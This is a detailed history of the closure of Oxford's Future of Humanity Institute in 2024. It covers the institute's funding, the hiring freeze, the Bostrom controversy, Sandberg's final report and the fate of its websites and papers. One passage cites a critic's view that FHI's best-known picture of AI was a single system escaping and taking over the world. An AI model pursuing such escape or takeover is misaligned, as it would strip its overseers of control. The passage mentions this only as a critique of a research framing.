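# What became of the Future of Humanity Institute's records and unfinished work after it closed in 2024

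## The institute and how it closed

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, especially the dangers that could end them. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. Its members helped start several fields that now have their own institutes and funders. These fields include the study of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential), the safety and governance of artificial intelligence, and longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

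FHI's first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it paid a few salaries at FHI for three years, as the journalist Tom Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The new institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy ("the Faculty"), where Bostrom already held a fellowship.

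In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director. One of them, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, stayed to the end and wrote the institute's final report. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts the peak at around 40 staff, in the years just before the pandemic, with interns, summer fellows and visitors on top of that. By then the work had split into groups with a good deal of autonomy:

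- The Governance of AI Program, which Allan Dafoe set up in 2017, studied how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, and it grew into FHI's largest team.
- The technical AI safety researchers, starting with Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, worked on how to keep AI systems controllable and truthful.
- Robert Long led a late programme on digital minds, which asked what AI sentience would mean for ethics and policy.
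- The biosecurity team studied pandemics and other biological threats, and during COVID-19 FHI researchers also set up an Epidemic Forecasting Project.
- Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term outcomes, and Sandberg extended it into a Grand Futures programme on the limits of what future civilisations could achieve.
- Three other lines of work belonged mostly to earlier years: the ethics of human enhancement, whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), and systemic risk in the insurance business.
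- The Research Scholars Programme, which the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt led from 2018, gave junior researchers two years to explore and choose their own questions.

### The £13.3 million grant

FHI had modest funding in its first decade. Sandberg's figures for the years to 2016 add up to a little over £4 million. About 60% of that came from Martin's school at Oxford, and the rest in equal parts from the reinsurer Amlin and private donors. Researchers sometimes took on less relevant projects to bring in money. Then Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of AI far more capable than people, became a bestseller, and larger grants followed. The biggest funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times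 FHI's total for the years to 2016, and the donation behind it was the largest the Faculty had ever received.

Much of the grant stayed unspent. Sandberg says this was because the Faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring altogether. The limits on hiring were especially damaging because the grant was mainly meant for staffing. According to Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Future of Humanity Institute*, the largest parts were for recruiting people to Cotton-Barratt's training programme and for attracting and keeping staff in biosecurity and AI governance.

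It is hard to say how much of the grant was left over, because the full amount was a maximum. Open Philanthropy recommended up to £13,428,434 over three years and committed $12,250,810 of it (roughly £9 million to £10 million at the time), with the rest conditional on successful hiring. So perhaps £4 million of the "unspent" grant was money that Open Philanthropy had not yet promised when it last updated the amount, in January 2021. The remainder would be money that FHI had been promised and did not use, and Sandberg does not say how much that was.

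There is also no public account of where that remainder went. Open Philanthropy's page lists no refund, and neither Sandberg nor Ough reports whether Oxford returned the money, kept it or used it for something else. The amount involved may also have been larger than the 2018 grant alone suggests. Open Philanthropy's database lists eight grants to FHI totaling about $20.4 million, including $3.1 million for research scholars in 2021, when the freeze had already begun. Another $400,000 for administration and operations went through the charity Effective Ventures Foundation UK instead of the university.

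### From the freeze to the closure

The freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020. Sandberg and the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) attribute it to the Faculty. Ough attributes it to the university, dates it to late 2020, and adds that it was occasionally eased through negotiation. FHI staff worked on temporary contracts, so the institute could shrink without dismissing anyone. People left or reached the end of their terms, and FHI could seldom replace them.

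The institute suffered its largest single loss in 2021, when the AI governance team left Oxford to become an independent organisation. Cotton-Barratt resigned that August. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations posts and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022. By then the headcount was back to where it had been when she arrived in 2017. The Faculty seconded a part-time administrator to replace her.

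In 2021, meanwhile, FHI moved from Littlegate House, its home since the early years, to Trajan House on the outskirts of Oxford. It shared the new offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. The two organisations had overlapping aims and people, but the move also tied FHI more closely to a movement in which, by Ough's account, the university had shown little interest. Late in 2022 the crypto business of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's main donors, collapsed in fraud, which damaged FHI's reputation too.

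In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996. In it he wrote that black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur while describing how others would hear such a claim. He published the email himself with an apology, which some of his staff thought insensitive. Oxford suspended him and opened an investigation, during which he could not contact colleagues or do any FHI business. Ough heard that the university would not discuss the institute's future with the staff because that was a matter for the director. The investigation ended in Bostrom's favour in August 2023. The university told him it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, and he went back to work.

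He returned only months before the institute closed. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The AI researcher Lewis Hammond found out in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk, told him that FHI was closing and asked for his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, gave a eulogy in an Oxford pub and then posted the closing statement online.

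### The rescue plans

Senior staff had spent much of this period looking for a solution. One idea was for Bostrom to keep charge of the research and hand the management to a chief executive. Another was to move FHI into one of Oxford's self-governing colleges. FHI also held talks with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. The last option was to leave Oxford altogether, as the governance team had done.

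None of it happened. Staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. They suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the physics transfer, but Ough cites no document or witness for this. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and by the staff's account this was badly received. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020. At that point the freeze had not yet done most of its damage, and FHI still had a large team to take elsewhere.

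### Why Oxford closed it

Oxford has explained very little. When Ough sent it detailed questions, it replied with the short statement it had already issued. In that statement, Oxford said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and that after such consideration "the decision was made to close the Future of Humanity Institute". It also acknowledged FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field" and said researchers elsewhere in Oxford were likely to continue it. Bostrom says the university privately gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. He says he asked whether the email had played a part and was told no, and Oxford has not contradicted his account.

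The dates partly support that denial, since the freeze came more than two years before the email surfaced. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday* said they had been consulted in a review of FHI's position before the email affair, and described the relationship as "already highly dysfunctional" by then.

Former staff mostly blame the Faculty. Sandberg writes of a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and reports that one administrator invented a unit of effort, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails that had to be read and written to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and the measures around it were meant to throttle FHI. Several said that relations got worse after a new Faculty chair, Chris Timpson, took over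 in 2018; Timpson declined to comment. FHI and the Faculty also had different purposes. A philosophy faculty earns its standing through papers in prestigious journals, and FHI, which had outgrown the Faculty and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers, cared much less about them.

Others who worked there put much of the blame on FHI itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member who had run much of its administration, wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Many of the offences were small, such as using Gmail instead of Outlook, travelling without risk assessments, and once forgetting to cancel a visitor's SIM card, which the Faculty kept paying for. Cotton-Barratt made a more serious criticism in his resignation letter. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead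 of FHI's relations with the university, and said the institute had suffered for it. The letter reached the Faculty through no action of Cotton-Barratt's, and Bostrom thinks it set FHI back administratively by about a year. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, goes further. She told Ough (2025), for *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, that one might want Bostrom's stubbornness in a philosopher but not in the head of an institute that had to survive in a political setting.

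These criticisms carry some weight because they come from insiders and because Sandberg concedes a good part of them. In the same final report where he complains of suffocation, he admits that FHI invested too little in university politics and made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford. In a more personal reflection in the LessWrong discussion *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024*, he compared FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole" and upset the neighbours when it tried to enlarge it.

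Ough compared FHI with the Global Priorities Institute, a younger group in the same Faculty with some of the same interests but a more conventional academic style. That institute was still open after FHI closed, which seemed to count against FHI, but it closed too at the end of July 2025. Its farewell page gives no reason, so the closure does not show that the Faculty did anything wrong. However, the institute can no longer be cited as proof that a better-behaved FHI would have lasted.

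The freeze most likely caused FHI to close, and FHI's own conduct had probably left it with little goodwill when the freeze came. Only the Faculty can explain why the freeze stayed in place for more than three years, and it has not done so.

### Records, unfinished work and tacit knowledge

FHI's staff had foreseen some of this. In 2019 they listed threats to the institute in a shared Google document and voted on them. Many of the entries were versions of "administrative headwinds", and some named a hiring freeze. Another entry was the risk that too much of FHI's research would end up in private Google documents and have little effect outside. It got 10 votes, and no entry got more than 15. The former colleague who described the document to Ough thought the same thing had happened to the document itself.

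A record is something that already exists in a fixed form, such as a paper, a web page, a set of minutes or a document in a private folder. Anyone with access can copy it quickly, and its survival is easy to check. Unfinished work, such as a half-written book or a project with a plan and some early results, is harder to save because it needs someone with the time, money and desire to continue it. Tacit knowledge is what a group knows how to do but has not written down, such as which questions to drop and how to criticise a draft. People learn it by working with others who have it, so an archive can describe it but cannot pass it on. The evidence for its survival is always indirect, mostly where people went and whether they kept working together.

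When a research institution closes, each line of its work can have one of four outcomes. First, the team can move together, usually as a spin-out, which is a team that leaves its parent institution to become a separate organisation. This preserves the most, because the team keeps its colleagues, plans and working habits. Second, individuals can each continue part of the work in new jobs, often with a new employer's priorities added. Third, people who never worked at FHI can take up the subject independently, which preserves the ideas but may not preserve the working habits. Fourth, the work can stop. The second and third outcomes differ in whether the people doing the work now also did it at FHI. A verdict of "stopped" is always the least certain, because it rests on finding no later work, and some of that work may be in private Google documents.

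## The final report as a record

The fullest account of FHI is the 92-page final report that Sandberg wrote as the institute was closing. He had joined in January 2006 and had seen almost everything that happened there. But he was also losing his job and writing about people he had worked with for up to 18 years, including a director with whom he had once shared lodgings. His report is a good guide to what FHI studied but a much weaker guide to how it was managed.

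### How Sandberg put it together

Sandberg calls the report an epitaph and "an oral history of FHI from some of its members". He uses "oral history" loosely, since oral histories are usually based on recorded interviews and this one has none. He drew on his own memory, old copies of FHI's web pages, and input from unnamed former colleagues. He warns that the report is neither impartial nor complete, and that others would have emphasized different things.

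Sandberg's own writing is hard to separate from his colleagues' input. A few passages clearly come from someone else, such as Bostrom's tribute to the administrators and an anonymous member's thoughts on whether anyone could copy FHI. Otherwise the text switches between "I", "we" and "Anders Sandberg", and a reader often cannot tell whose judgement a sentence expresses. This matters more in passages about the Faculty than in a list of papers, because a complaint could be one man's view or the whole staff's.

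The Oxford University Research Archive (ORA), the university's permanent repository for research outputs, received Sandberg's report on 12 April 2024, four days before FHI closed. The report describes the closure in the past tense, so Sandberg presumably knew the date in advance. The Oxford Times gave 12 April as the publication date, but the public announcement of the report came with the news of the closure. ORA lists the publication date as 1 January 2024, which must be a placeholder. It lists the peer review status as "Reviewed (other)" and names no reviewer, so perhaps no one outside FHI read the report before it appeared.

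### What it preserves

About a third of the report is a survey of research topics, from existential risk to the search for alien intelligence. For each topic, Sandberg explains the question, says who worked on it and cites the main papers. The whole report has 155 footnotes, many of which link to archived copies of web pages that no longer exist. Sandberg is fairly careful about credit, saying that FHI was often not the only early actor and that outside associates in many cases did most of the work to build a field.

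A shorter history comes before the survey and includes things a reader could not learn from the papers, such as why FHI largely stopped working on human enhancement after publishing widely cited papers on it in its first years. Sandberg says that existential risk and AI had come to look more urgent, and that the academic debate on enhancement had settled into fixed positions, which left less for a new paper to change. FHI made this choice more than a decade before Oxford closed the institute.

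Another example is FHI's early publication list, which is a partly misleading guide to the institute's priorities. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg says that a fair amount of this work may have existed mainly to fulfil grants. Staff also felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as respectable. ENHANCE, an EU-funded project on human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008, required a set of agreed "deliverables", which staff produced while trying to protect time for the questions that really interested them.

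The list of successes and failures takes up only two or three pages. Among the successes, Sandberg counts working on topics before they became fashionable and hiring administrators who were curious about the research. He concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large amount of funding. FHI left much of its own biggest grant unspent. The failures include neglecting university politics and not changing FHI's informal structure as it grew. Sandberg then gives some advice for anyone who wants to start another FHI.

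An appendix traces the institute's stated mission through successive versions of its website. In October 2005 FHI aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". By 2008 it promised only to "bring excellent scholarship to bear on big picture questions", which Sandberg calls blander, and in 2011 it described itself as the leading research centre of its kind, which he calls boastful. Most of these statements also survive in web archives, but the appendix adds private staff discussions. At a strategy meeting in 2011 staff agreed that FHI was "primarily about improving the future of humanity", and in 2014 they noted that perhaps they should add "understanding" to "improving". The change in wording is small, but it bears on whether the institute saw knowledge as a goal in itself or only as a means. The last public version dates from 2020, because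 FHI lost the ability to update its site in 2022.

The report's photographs fill its last 25 pages and appear on many earlier ones, and for some events they may be the only public record of who was in the room. One shows six people, all named, discussing AI safety on 20 January 2018, but the caption to a meeting with the Global Priorities Institute lists one participant as "???". Several pictures show whiteboards with work in progress, such as Sandberg's estimates from April 2008 of how fast a tiny black hole or a strangelet (a hypothetical particle of exotic matter) would grow inside a planet. These pictures don't record the conversation around the equations. There is also a floor plan of the offices in October 2019, when they were at their most crowded.

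The report also contains ordinary mistakes. One caption dates a well-known AI conference in Puerto Rico to January 2016, while the main text correctly puts it in 2015. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, an independent chronology on a site hosted by Issa Rice, dates the conference to 2 to 5 January 2015. Such mistakes are minor, but they are a reason to check any date in the report that matters.

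### What Sandberg left out

The largest gap is the year 2023. In one paragraph Sandberg goes from the freeze of 2020 and the departures that followed to the Faculty's decision in late 2023 not to renew contracts. He does not mention the 1996 email, Bostrom's suspension or the university's investigation anywhere in the 92 pages. He must have remembered them, since Ough reports that he posted Bostrom's apology on Twitter because Bostrom did not use the site. Sandberg also leaves out Bankman-Fried, even in the pages on effective altruism. He mentions Cotton-Barratt as a researcher and as the leader of the Research Scholars Programme, but omits his resignation.

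The report criticises FHI's management only very mildly. Sandberg writes that a growing organisation must replace its early informal structure without causing "administrative sclerosis or lack of delegation", and that FHI "somewhat failed" at this. He does not say who failed to delegate. The same complaint appears in Cotton-Barratt's letter, but readers who don't know about the letter will probably take Sandberg's version for a general remark about organisations.

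In the final report, Sandberg mentions unpublished work only in passing. He writes that FHI had 32 papers "in preparation" in 2007, but not how many of them were published. He notes that most results of the Grand Futures programme are in a book he had not yet published. The report does not list the drafts that staff had on their computers or in shared documents when the institute closed.

Negative results are even scarcer. Sandberg explains that much of FHI's work was exploratory, and that staff often began by checking whether a topic could be investigated. Some topics must have failed that check, but his survey consists almost entirely of ones that passed. Enhancement and insurance are the only topics for which he explains why FHI moved on. The closest he comes to a negative finding is his remark that surveys of AI experts revealed little consensus about the future, and that there is good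 reason to doubt their forecasts anyway. Ough mentions a researcher who was briefly overjoyed because he thought he had solved AI safety. Neither writer records what the idea was or why it did not work, which anyone who later has the same idea would need to know.

The final report does not list open projects. When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked which questions FHI would like others to continue, another reader pointed to a separate post by Sandberg. The report mentions some unfinished work at scattered points in its survey, usually by noting that a paper opened the way for further research, but it does not specify what remained to be done or who might do it.

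Some of these omissions have good reasons. The suspension was a personnel matter that the university had settled in Bostrom's favour, and a farewell was perhaps not the place to reopen it. Leaving out the drafts and the research that led nowhere is harder to excuse. Listing them would have embarrassed hardly anyone, and Sandberg was one of the few people who could have done it.

### The argument over a one-sided history

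Three days after the closure, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote on his blog about the report by Sandberg, a friend of his. He praised it as a "personal memoir", but said that its three short paragraphs on FHI's own failings were "hardly the full story". He had no inside knowledge, but guessed from his own way of thinking that someone who sees lowering the chance of human extinction by one part in a million as obviously urgent can find it almost perverse to justify the work by ordinary academic standards. They may then start to ignore the university's rituals, he suggested, and after enough years of this their relationship with the university breaks down.

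On the Effective Altruism Forum, many commenters could not understand why a university would freeze an institute that brought it money and attention. Some suggested jealous philosophers or a bureaucracy that wanted the funds for itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had dealt with the Faculty for four years, expected that the biggest single cause was "garden variety incompetence" by Bostrom in managing the relationship with the Faculty. He later explained that he had taken the phrase from the question he was answering. He also objected that both FHI and the commenters were telling a one-sided story whose omissions misled people.

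Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, defended Bostrom. He granted that Bostrom had probably made many mistakes in dealing with the university, but argued that FHI had kept its independence and produced important ideas for longer than other institutes in a similar position, which had given in to outside pressure and become hollow. He considered FHI's history a success by that measure. He included Ó hÉigeartaigh's later institutes in Cambridge among the bad examples, and several commenters complained that he gave no evidence for this.

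Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that FHI's independence mostly did not require poor relations with Oxford. He agreed that Bostrom had been right to protect the research and had sometimes suffered for it, but said that much of the friction came from plain administrative failures. He also pointed out that Bostrom had known what Oxford was like, had chosen to be there, and had benefited from its name. The small offences that annoyed the Faculty, such as an uncancelled SIM card, support him because they did nothing to protect freedom of thought, but they do not show that better manners would have prevented the freeze. Ó hÉigeartaigh had left FHI years before the freeze began, so his testimony is strongest on how the trouble started, and he too said that Oxford behaved very badly at times.

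Another former administrator, who had held the same role for three and a half years, divided the blame differently but credited Ó hÉigeartaigh with helping to keep FHI alive and urged people to take his view seriously. Habryka later wrote that, after speaking privately with others who had been at FHI, he had more sympathy for the worry that people were rewriting its history.

A related complaint concerned Bostrom's tribute to the administrators, which Sandberg prints in full. Bostrom praises their "heroic efforts" and the extreme hours they worked. The report presents this work as devotion and does not mention the harm to the people involved. One commenter had mixed feelings about such praise because the sacrifices had done terrible damage to some people's health, families and careers. A former member of staff agreed, saying that FHI used to praise people for working absurd hours when it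 should have fixed the problems that made the hours necessary, and that this culture was part of the reason they had left.

### Ough's two accounts and the resignation letter

Apart from Sandberg's account, most of what is publicly known about FHI's last years comes from Ough's magazine article and the later chapter in his book. Ough interviewed Bostrom, Sandberg and other former staff, some of them anonymously. He had visited FHI as a young newspaper reporter around 2015 and been dazzled by it. His article carries a note that the magazine receives funding from Open Philanthropy, which was FHI's main funder, and Bostrom hosts the chapter on his website. Ough still printed serious criticism, but these connections help to explain his affectionate tone.

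Ough's account also relies partly on Sandberg's final report, which it quotes repeatedly, for instance on the crowded desks and on the grant that took 308 emails. When the two agree on a detail like that, their agreement doesn't confirm it independently. His account is most useful where he reports what he heard himself.

Ough's most important contribution is his summary of the resignation letter that Cotton-Barratt addressed to Bostrom in August 2021 and shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies. The letter has not been published, so everyone else depends on this summary, which Ough wrote after asking Cotton-Barratt to show him the letter. Ough describes its tone as gentle and conciliatory and its substance as serious. Besides the complaints about delegation and about neglecting the university, Cotton-Barratt wrote that Bostrom was disinclined to put effort into communicating with his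 staff. In 2024 Cotton-Barratt told Ough that Bostrom had done "a great job building FHI", and that he had written the letter hoping to help FHI improve. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and attributed it to an effective altruist habit of extreme openness.

The letter is better evidence than most of what people said after the closure, because its author had no closure to explain away and was writing to colleagues who could check what he said. It also shows that by 2021 a senior colleague had criticized the director in writing over delegation, a criticism that Sandberg's final report repeats without directing it at anyone.

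Ough is also more willing to report failures. Sandberg describes a COVID-19 forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day. Ough adds that its leader wanted to expand it and had been offered a grant, but the university's procedures made the money too difficult to accept, and the expansion never happened. Sandberg writes that the institute "still functioned" during the pandemic. Ough describes the years after the pandemic as a slow decline, with boxes unopened for months in the new offices, senior staff coming in less often, and seminars dwindling by late 2022.

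The chapter includes criticism of FHI's research, which is entirely absent from the final report. Cremer, the former research scholar, told Ough that a good part of FHI's work was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risk. She mainly objected to sorting existential risks into separate categories such as AI, pandemics and climate change. She would look instead for the institutions and incentives that produce many dangers at once. Ough gives the example of factory farming, which makes pandemics more likely because a few people collect the profits while everyone shares the risk. FHI people usually answered that this approach is valid but unlikely to yield quick results, especially for a small institute. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, thought FHI's best-known picture of AI, a single system that escapes and takes over the world,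 was out of date because AI seemed to be developing into many systems. He added that it would be harsh to call this a mistake, since meaningful AI did not exist when Bostrom popularised the idea. Sandberg does cite an alternative to that picture from within FHI, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), but he includes no outside critics.

Neither writer has the Faculty's own account. Former FHI staff relay its complaints, so even the case against FHI comes mostly from people who belonged to it.

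### Hostile coverage and the independent timeline

The Guardian's coverage was less affectionate, with the headline "Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher". Ough complains that the paper played up a single donation and retold the scandals of effective altruism. The complaint is fair about the headline, but the donation and the scandals were real. Sandberg leaves the scandals out of the final report. He records that FHI researchers received $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, but does not mention that Musk was behind the money.

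The Center for Genetics and Society, a critic of human genetic enhancement, published an even harsher verdict, *End of the Future of Humanity*, a week after the closure. It listed transhumanism among a set of "pernicious ideologies" and recommended the Guardian's article for the damaging details it uncovered. The group also speculated that Bankman-Fried's disgrace might have influenced the university, but the freeze began two years before his business collapsed, so at most the scandal made a bad situation worse.

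The hostile accounts are weak on causes, but they raise the subject of eugenics, which Sandberg avoids. Critics of longtermism, including Émile Torres, who found Bostrom's 1996 email, have argued that a form of eugenics lies behind the movement. The email predates FHI by nine years and is poor evidence about the motives of the dozens of people who later worked there. Still, FHI published for years on how to improve human beings, including a paper on selecting embryos for intelligence. Sandberg gives that work its own section and cites the embryo paper without mentioning that anyone objected to it as eugenics.

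The independent timeline on Timelines Wiki contains almost no opinions. It gives arrival dates for many researchers and departure dates for some, whereas Sandberg seldom records departures. Nick Beckstead, for example, stayed from June 2013 to November 2014. The timeline also includes grants too small for Sandberg's history, such as $115,652 from Open Philanthropy for biosecurity in 2016, and it tracks FHI's internal reviews, which began as bimonthly progress reports in April 2006. Its compilers found no annual or achievement reports for 2011 to 2015, apart from a short overview of 2014, so Sandberg's history is especially useful for the period in which *Superintelligence* was being written.

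The timeline also has faults. Its summary table jumps from 2015 to 2021, skipping FHI's largest years, although the detailed entries cover some of them. One entry confuses the titles of two different papers. The summary also attributes the closure to a controversy involving Bostrom, although the freeze came before the controversy. The sources also disagree on smaller points. Sandberg dates the start of FHI's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre to 2016 and the timeline dates it to 2015, perhaps because the money came a year before the work. Ough writes that FHI staff co-founded the blog Overcoming Bias, but according to Timelines Wiki, the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI associate, started it with early support from FHI.

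Occasionally the sources together make it possible to trace a single unfinished piece of work. In January 2009 Bostrom proposed on Overcoming Bias that a person unsure which moral theory is true should imagine the theories as parties in a parliament, with seats in proportion to how likely each one seems. He said he was writing a paper on this with Ord. According to Timelines Wiki, the paper still seemed to be unpublished in 2018. In a footnote, Sandberg cites a 2021 technical report (a paper that FHI published itself) by Toby Newberry and Ord on the same approach. That report appeared twelve years after Bostrom's post, without him as an author, and neither source shows whether it used anything from the original draft.

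## The websites, the papers and the internal records

Readers can trace the history of the moral parliament paper only because a 2009 blog post and a 2021 technical report are still online. Much of FHI's other work was on its university website, fhi.ox.ac.uk, which was largely empty the day after the institute closed. The surviving papers and pages are now stored in several places with different owners, most of whom have no duty to keep them.

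### From the old site to the memorial site

FHI took its website seriously at the start. Ough reports that Sandberg, at his job interview in Oxford in 2005, told the panel about his skill in web design as well as about neuroscience. Sandberg mentions the loss of access to the site in 2022 only briefly and does not explain it.

The pages stayed readable for about two more years. Sandberg cites a copy of one news item from September 2023 and copies of four other pages from 7 April 2024, nine days before the closure. But the site was badly out of date by then. A stored copy of the Future of Humanity Institute's publications list has more than 300 entries but none later than 2021, so it lacks all three technical reports that FHI issued in 2022.

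Ord almost certainly posted the closing statement on the memorial site, futureofhumanityinstitute.org, because FHI had lost control of its old site two years earlier. Ough writes that a landing page replaced "the website" of FHI on 16 April 2024, and that Ord "updated FHI's website" after the farewell in the pub, which sounds like the old site. But a news post from that week, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, quotes the statement from a copy of the memorial site in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of dated copies of web pages. That copy is stamped just after 1 a.m. Oxford time on 17 April, a few hours after the closure.

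That afternoon Ben Millwood edited the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on FHI to list both addresses. He called the memorial site the "post-shutdown website" and wrote that there seemed to be "not much still there" at the old one. So someone had removed most of the old pages between 7 and 17 April, presumably someone at the university, since FHI could not. Ough's wording may also be partly right, if the same person put a notice or a redirect at the old address. Stored copies of the old pages still turn up elsewhere, but they do not show that the address works today, so it is safest to assume that old links no longer lead to their original pages.

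The memorial site does not list who built it or who maintains it now. Ord is the only person any account connects with it, and Ough credits him only with posting the statement. The forum post that announced Sandberg's report linked to a copy on Squarespace, a commercial service for building websites. The copy's address shows that it was uploaded on the morning of 13 April 2024. The address also contains an identifier for the website the file belongs to. Such identifiers usually begin with their creation date in code, and this one decodes to 4 April. (The file's own identifier decodes to the minute it was uploaded, which supports the method.) If that website is the memorial site, as seems very likely, someone started building it twelve days before FHI closed, and a few people used the notice they were given to have it ready on the day.

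Someone was still editing the Future of Humanity Institute's memorial site more than a year after the institute closed. The front page now links to Ough's magazine article and his book chapter, both published after the closure. The chapter, Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, is a file with printer's marks dated 21 June 2025, so the link must be more recent than that. The front page also lists seven books and about 60 key papers under headings such as "Biological Risk" and "Grand Futures". *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom's 2012 paper on the goals advanced AI systems would have, appears under both AI safety and human enhancement.

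### The technical reports and the 13 other papers

Only a small part of FHI's work depends on the memorial site. According to the introduction to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers*, most of the books and papers are available online from their publishers. The page therefore keeps "for posterity" what FHI issued only as technical reports or on its own website.

The larger group is the 26 technical reports, which run from a 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks to Sandberg's final report. The page describes them as a "complete archive", and the numbering supports that, because each year's reports are numbered from 1 with no gaps. There are none for 2009, 2014 or 2023.

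FHI said it had the series because some papers were "too brief, technical, or far from the mainstream interest" for a journal, though that description doesn't fit every paper in it. *Racing to the Precipice*, a model of competition between AI developers, was a technical report in 2013 and a journal article in 2016. Bostrom's paper on openness in AI development also began as a technical report and was published in a journal within a year. For these two, the archive preserves early versions of papers that readers can find elsewhere. But Sandberg cites Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, one of FHI's best-known works on AI, only as a technical report.

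The series is also an unrepresentative sample of FHI's work. Sandberg wrote or co-wrote at least eight of the 26 reports, and Armstrong six. None comes from Dafoe's governance programme, which was FHI's largest team, and only one comes from the biosecurity team, a 2020 proposal for a national institute for biological security. Those teams published in journals, in preprints and on other websites. A historian who relied on the technical reports alone would conclude that FHI worked mostly on decision theory, brain emulation and the far future.

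The 13 other papers came from the old site, and the memorial site describes them as either "unavailable elsewhere or very difficult to access". Some are difficult to access rather than unavailable. Ord's *Global poverty and the demands of morality* is a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, and a 2014 British government report includes a paper by Beckstead and Ord on risks from emerging technology. Others only ever had a small audience, such as Armstrong's 2015 note on a technique in reinforcement learning (training an AI system by reward) or the governance team's response to a European Commission consultation in 2020. The old list labels Sandberg's simulation of how brain emulation might develop "Working Paper #2014-1". FHI had evidently begun a second numbered series that year, but no other paper from it appears on either list.

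The memorial site leaves out several works that fit the same description as the 13. The old list includes two 2013 papers on errors in insurance modelling, by Armstrong, Beckstead, Sandberg and others, and a set of reports that Sandberg wrote in 2007 for the EU's ENHANCE project, but the memorial site has none of these. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), which FHI published itself, is also missing, though the Centre for the Governance of AI, the organisation that FHI's governance team became, has it online. There may have been good reasons for each omission, but the memorial site doesn't give any or list what it left out.

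The old publications list is also untidy. It includes papers that Bostrom and Sandberg wrote as early as 1999, six years before FHI existed, and books by outsiders to which a member had contributed a chapter. Some papers appear twice. One entry from 2019 is a paper on black hole entropy by Carina Prunkl and Christopher Timpson, the chair of the Faculty that froze FHI's hiring a year later. The entry for Owain Evans's doctoral thesis has no link, only the note "Available on request".

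The memorial site hosts about 40 papers and links to about 60, with some overlap, while the old list had over 300. Most of the rest are journal articles, which are in no danger of being lost. At most a few dozen works, those that had no publisher, are at risk, and nobody has published a check of which ones are missing.

### The stores and how each could fail

The memorial site is the easiest store of records to use, but it is probably also the most easily lost. Someone has to keep paying for the domain name and hosting. If the payments stop, the pages will go offline, and a stranger could eventually register the name and put anything there. Staff at an institute would notice an unpaid bill, but a site with no named owner depends on one or two people remembering to pay and telling someone else if they stop.

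One link on the front page leads to a Google Scholar search for articles by FHI or mentioning it, which finds papers but does not store them. Another leads to the Internet Archive's snapshots of the old site, where anyone who wants an old news item, job advertisement or staff page has to look.

The Wayback Machine is therefore the main store for everything on the old site that was not a paper. About 20 of Sandberg's 155 footnotes rely on it, and the earliest copy he cites is from 13 October 2005. However, it has a page only if its software visited or someone requested a copy, so a page can have many copies while a document linked from it has none. The Internet Archive also considers site owners' requests to remove pages, and Oxford owns the old address. In October 2024 a cyberattack took the service offline for several days, during which there was no obvious way to read the FHI documents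 that have no other known address.

The four copies from 7 April 2024 have attracted some curiosity because of their date. They are copies of an announcement of the 2018 grant, a description of the AI strategy centre and two posts on setting priorities. Their time stamps fall within one minute, so they look like part of one batch. The Wayback Machine makes copies both automatically and on request, and the time stamps do not show which happened here.

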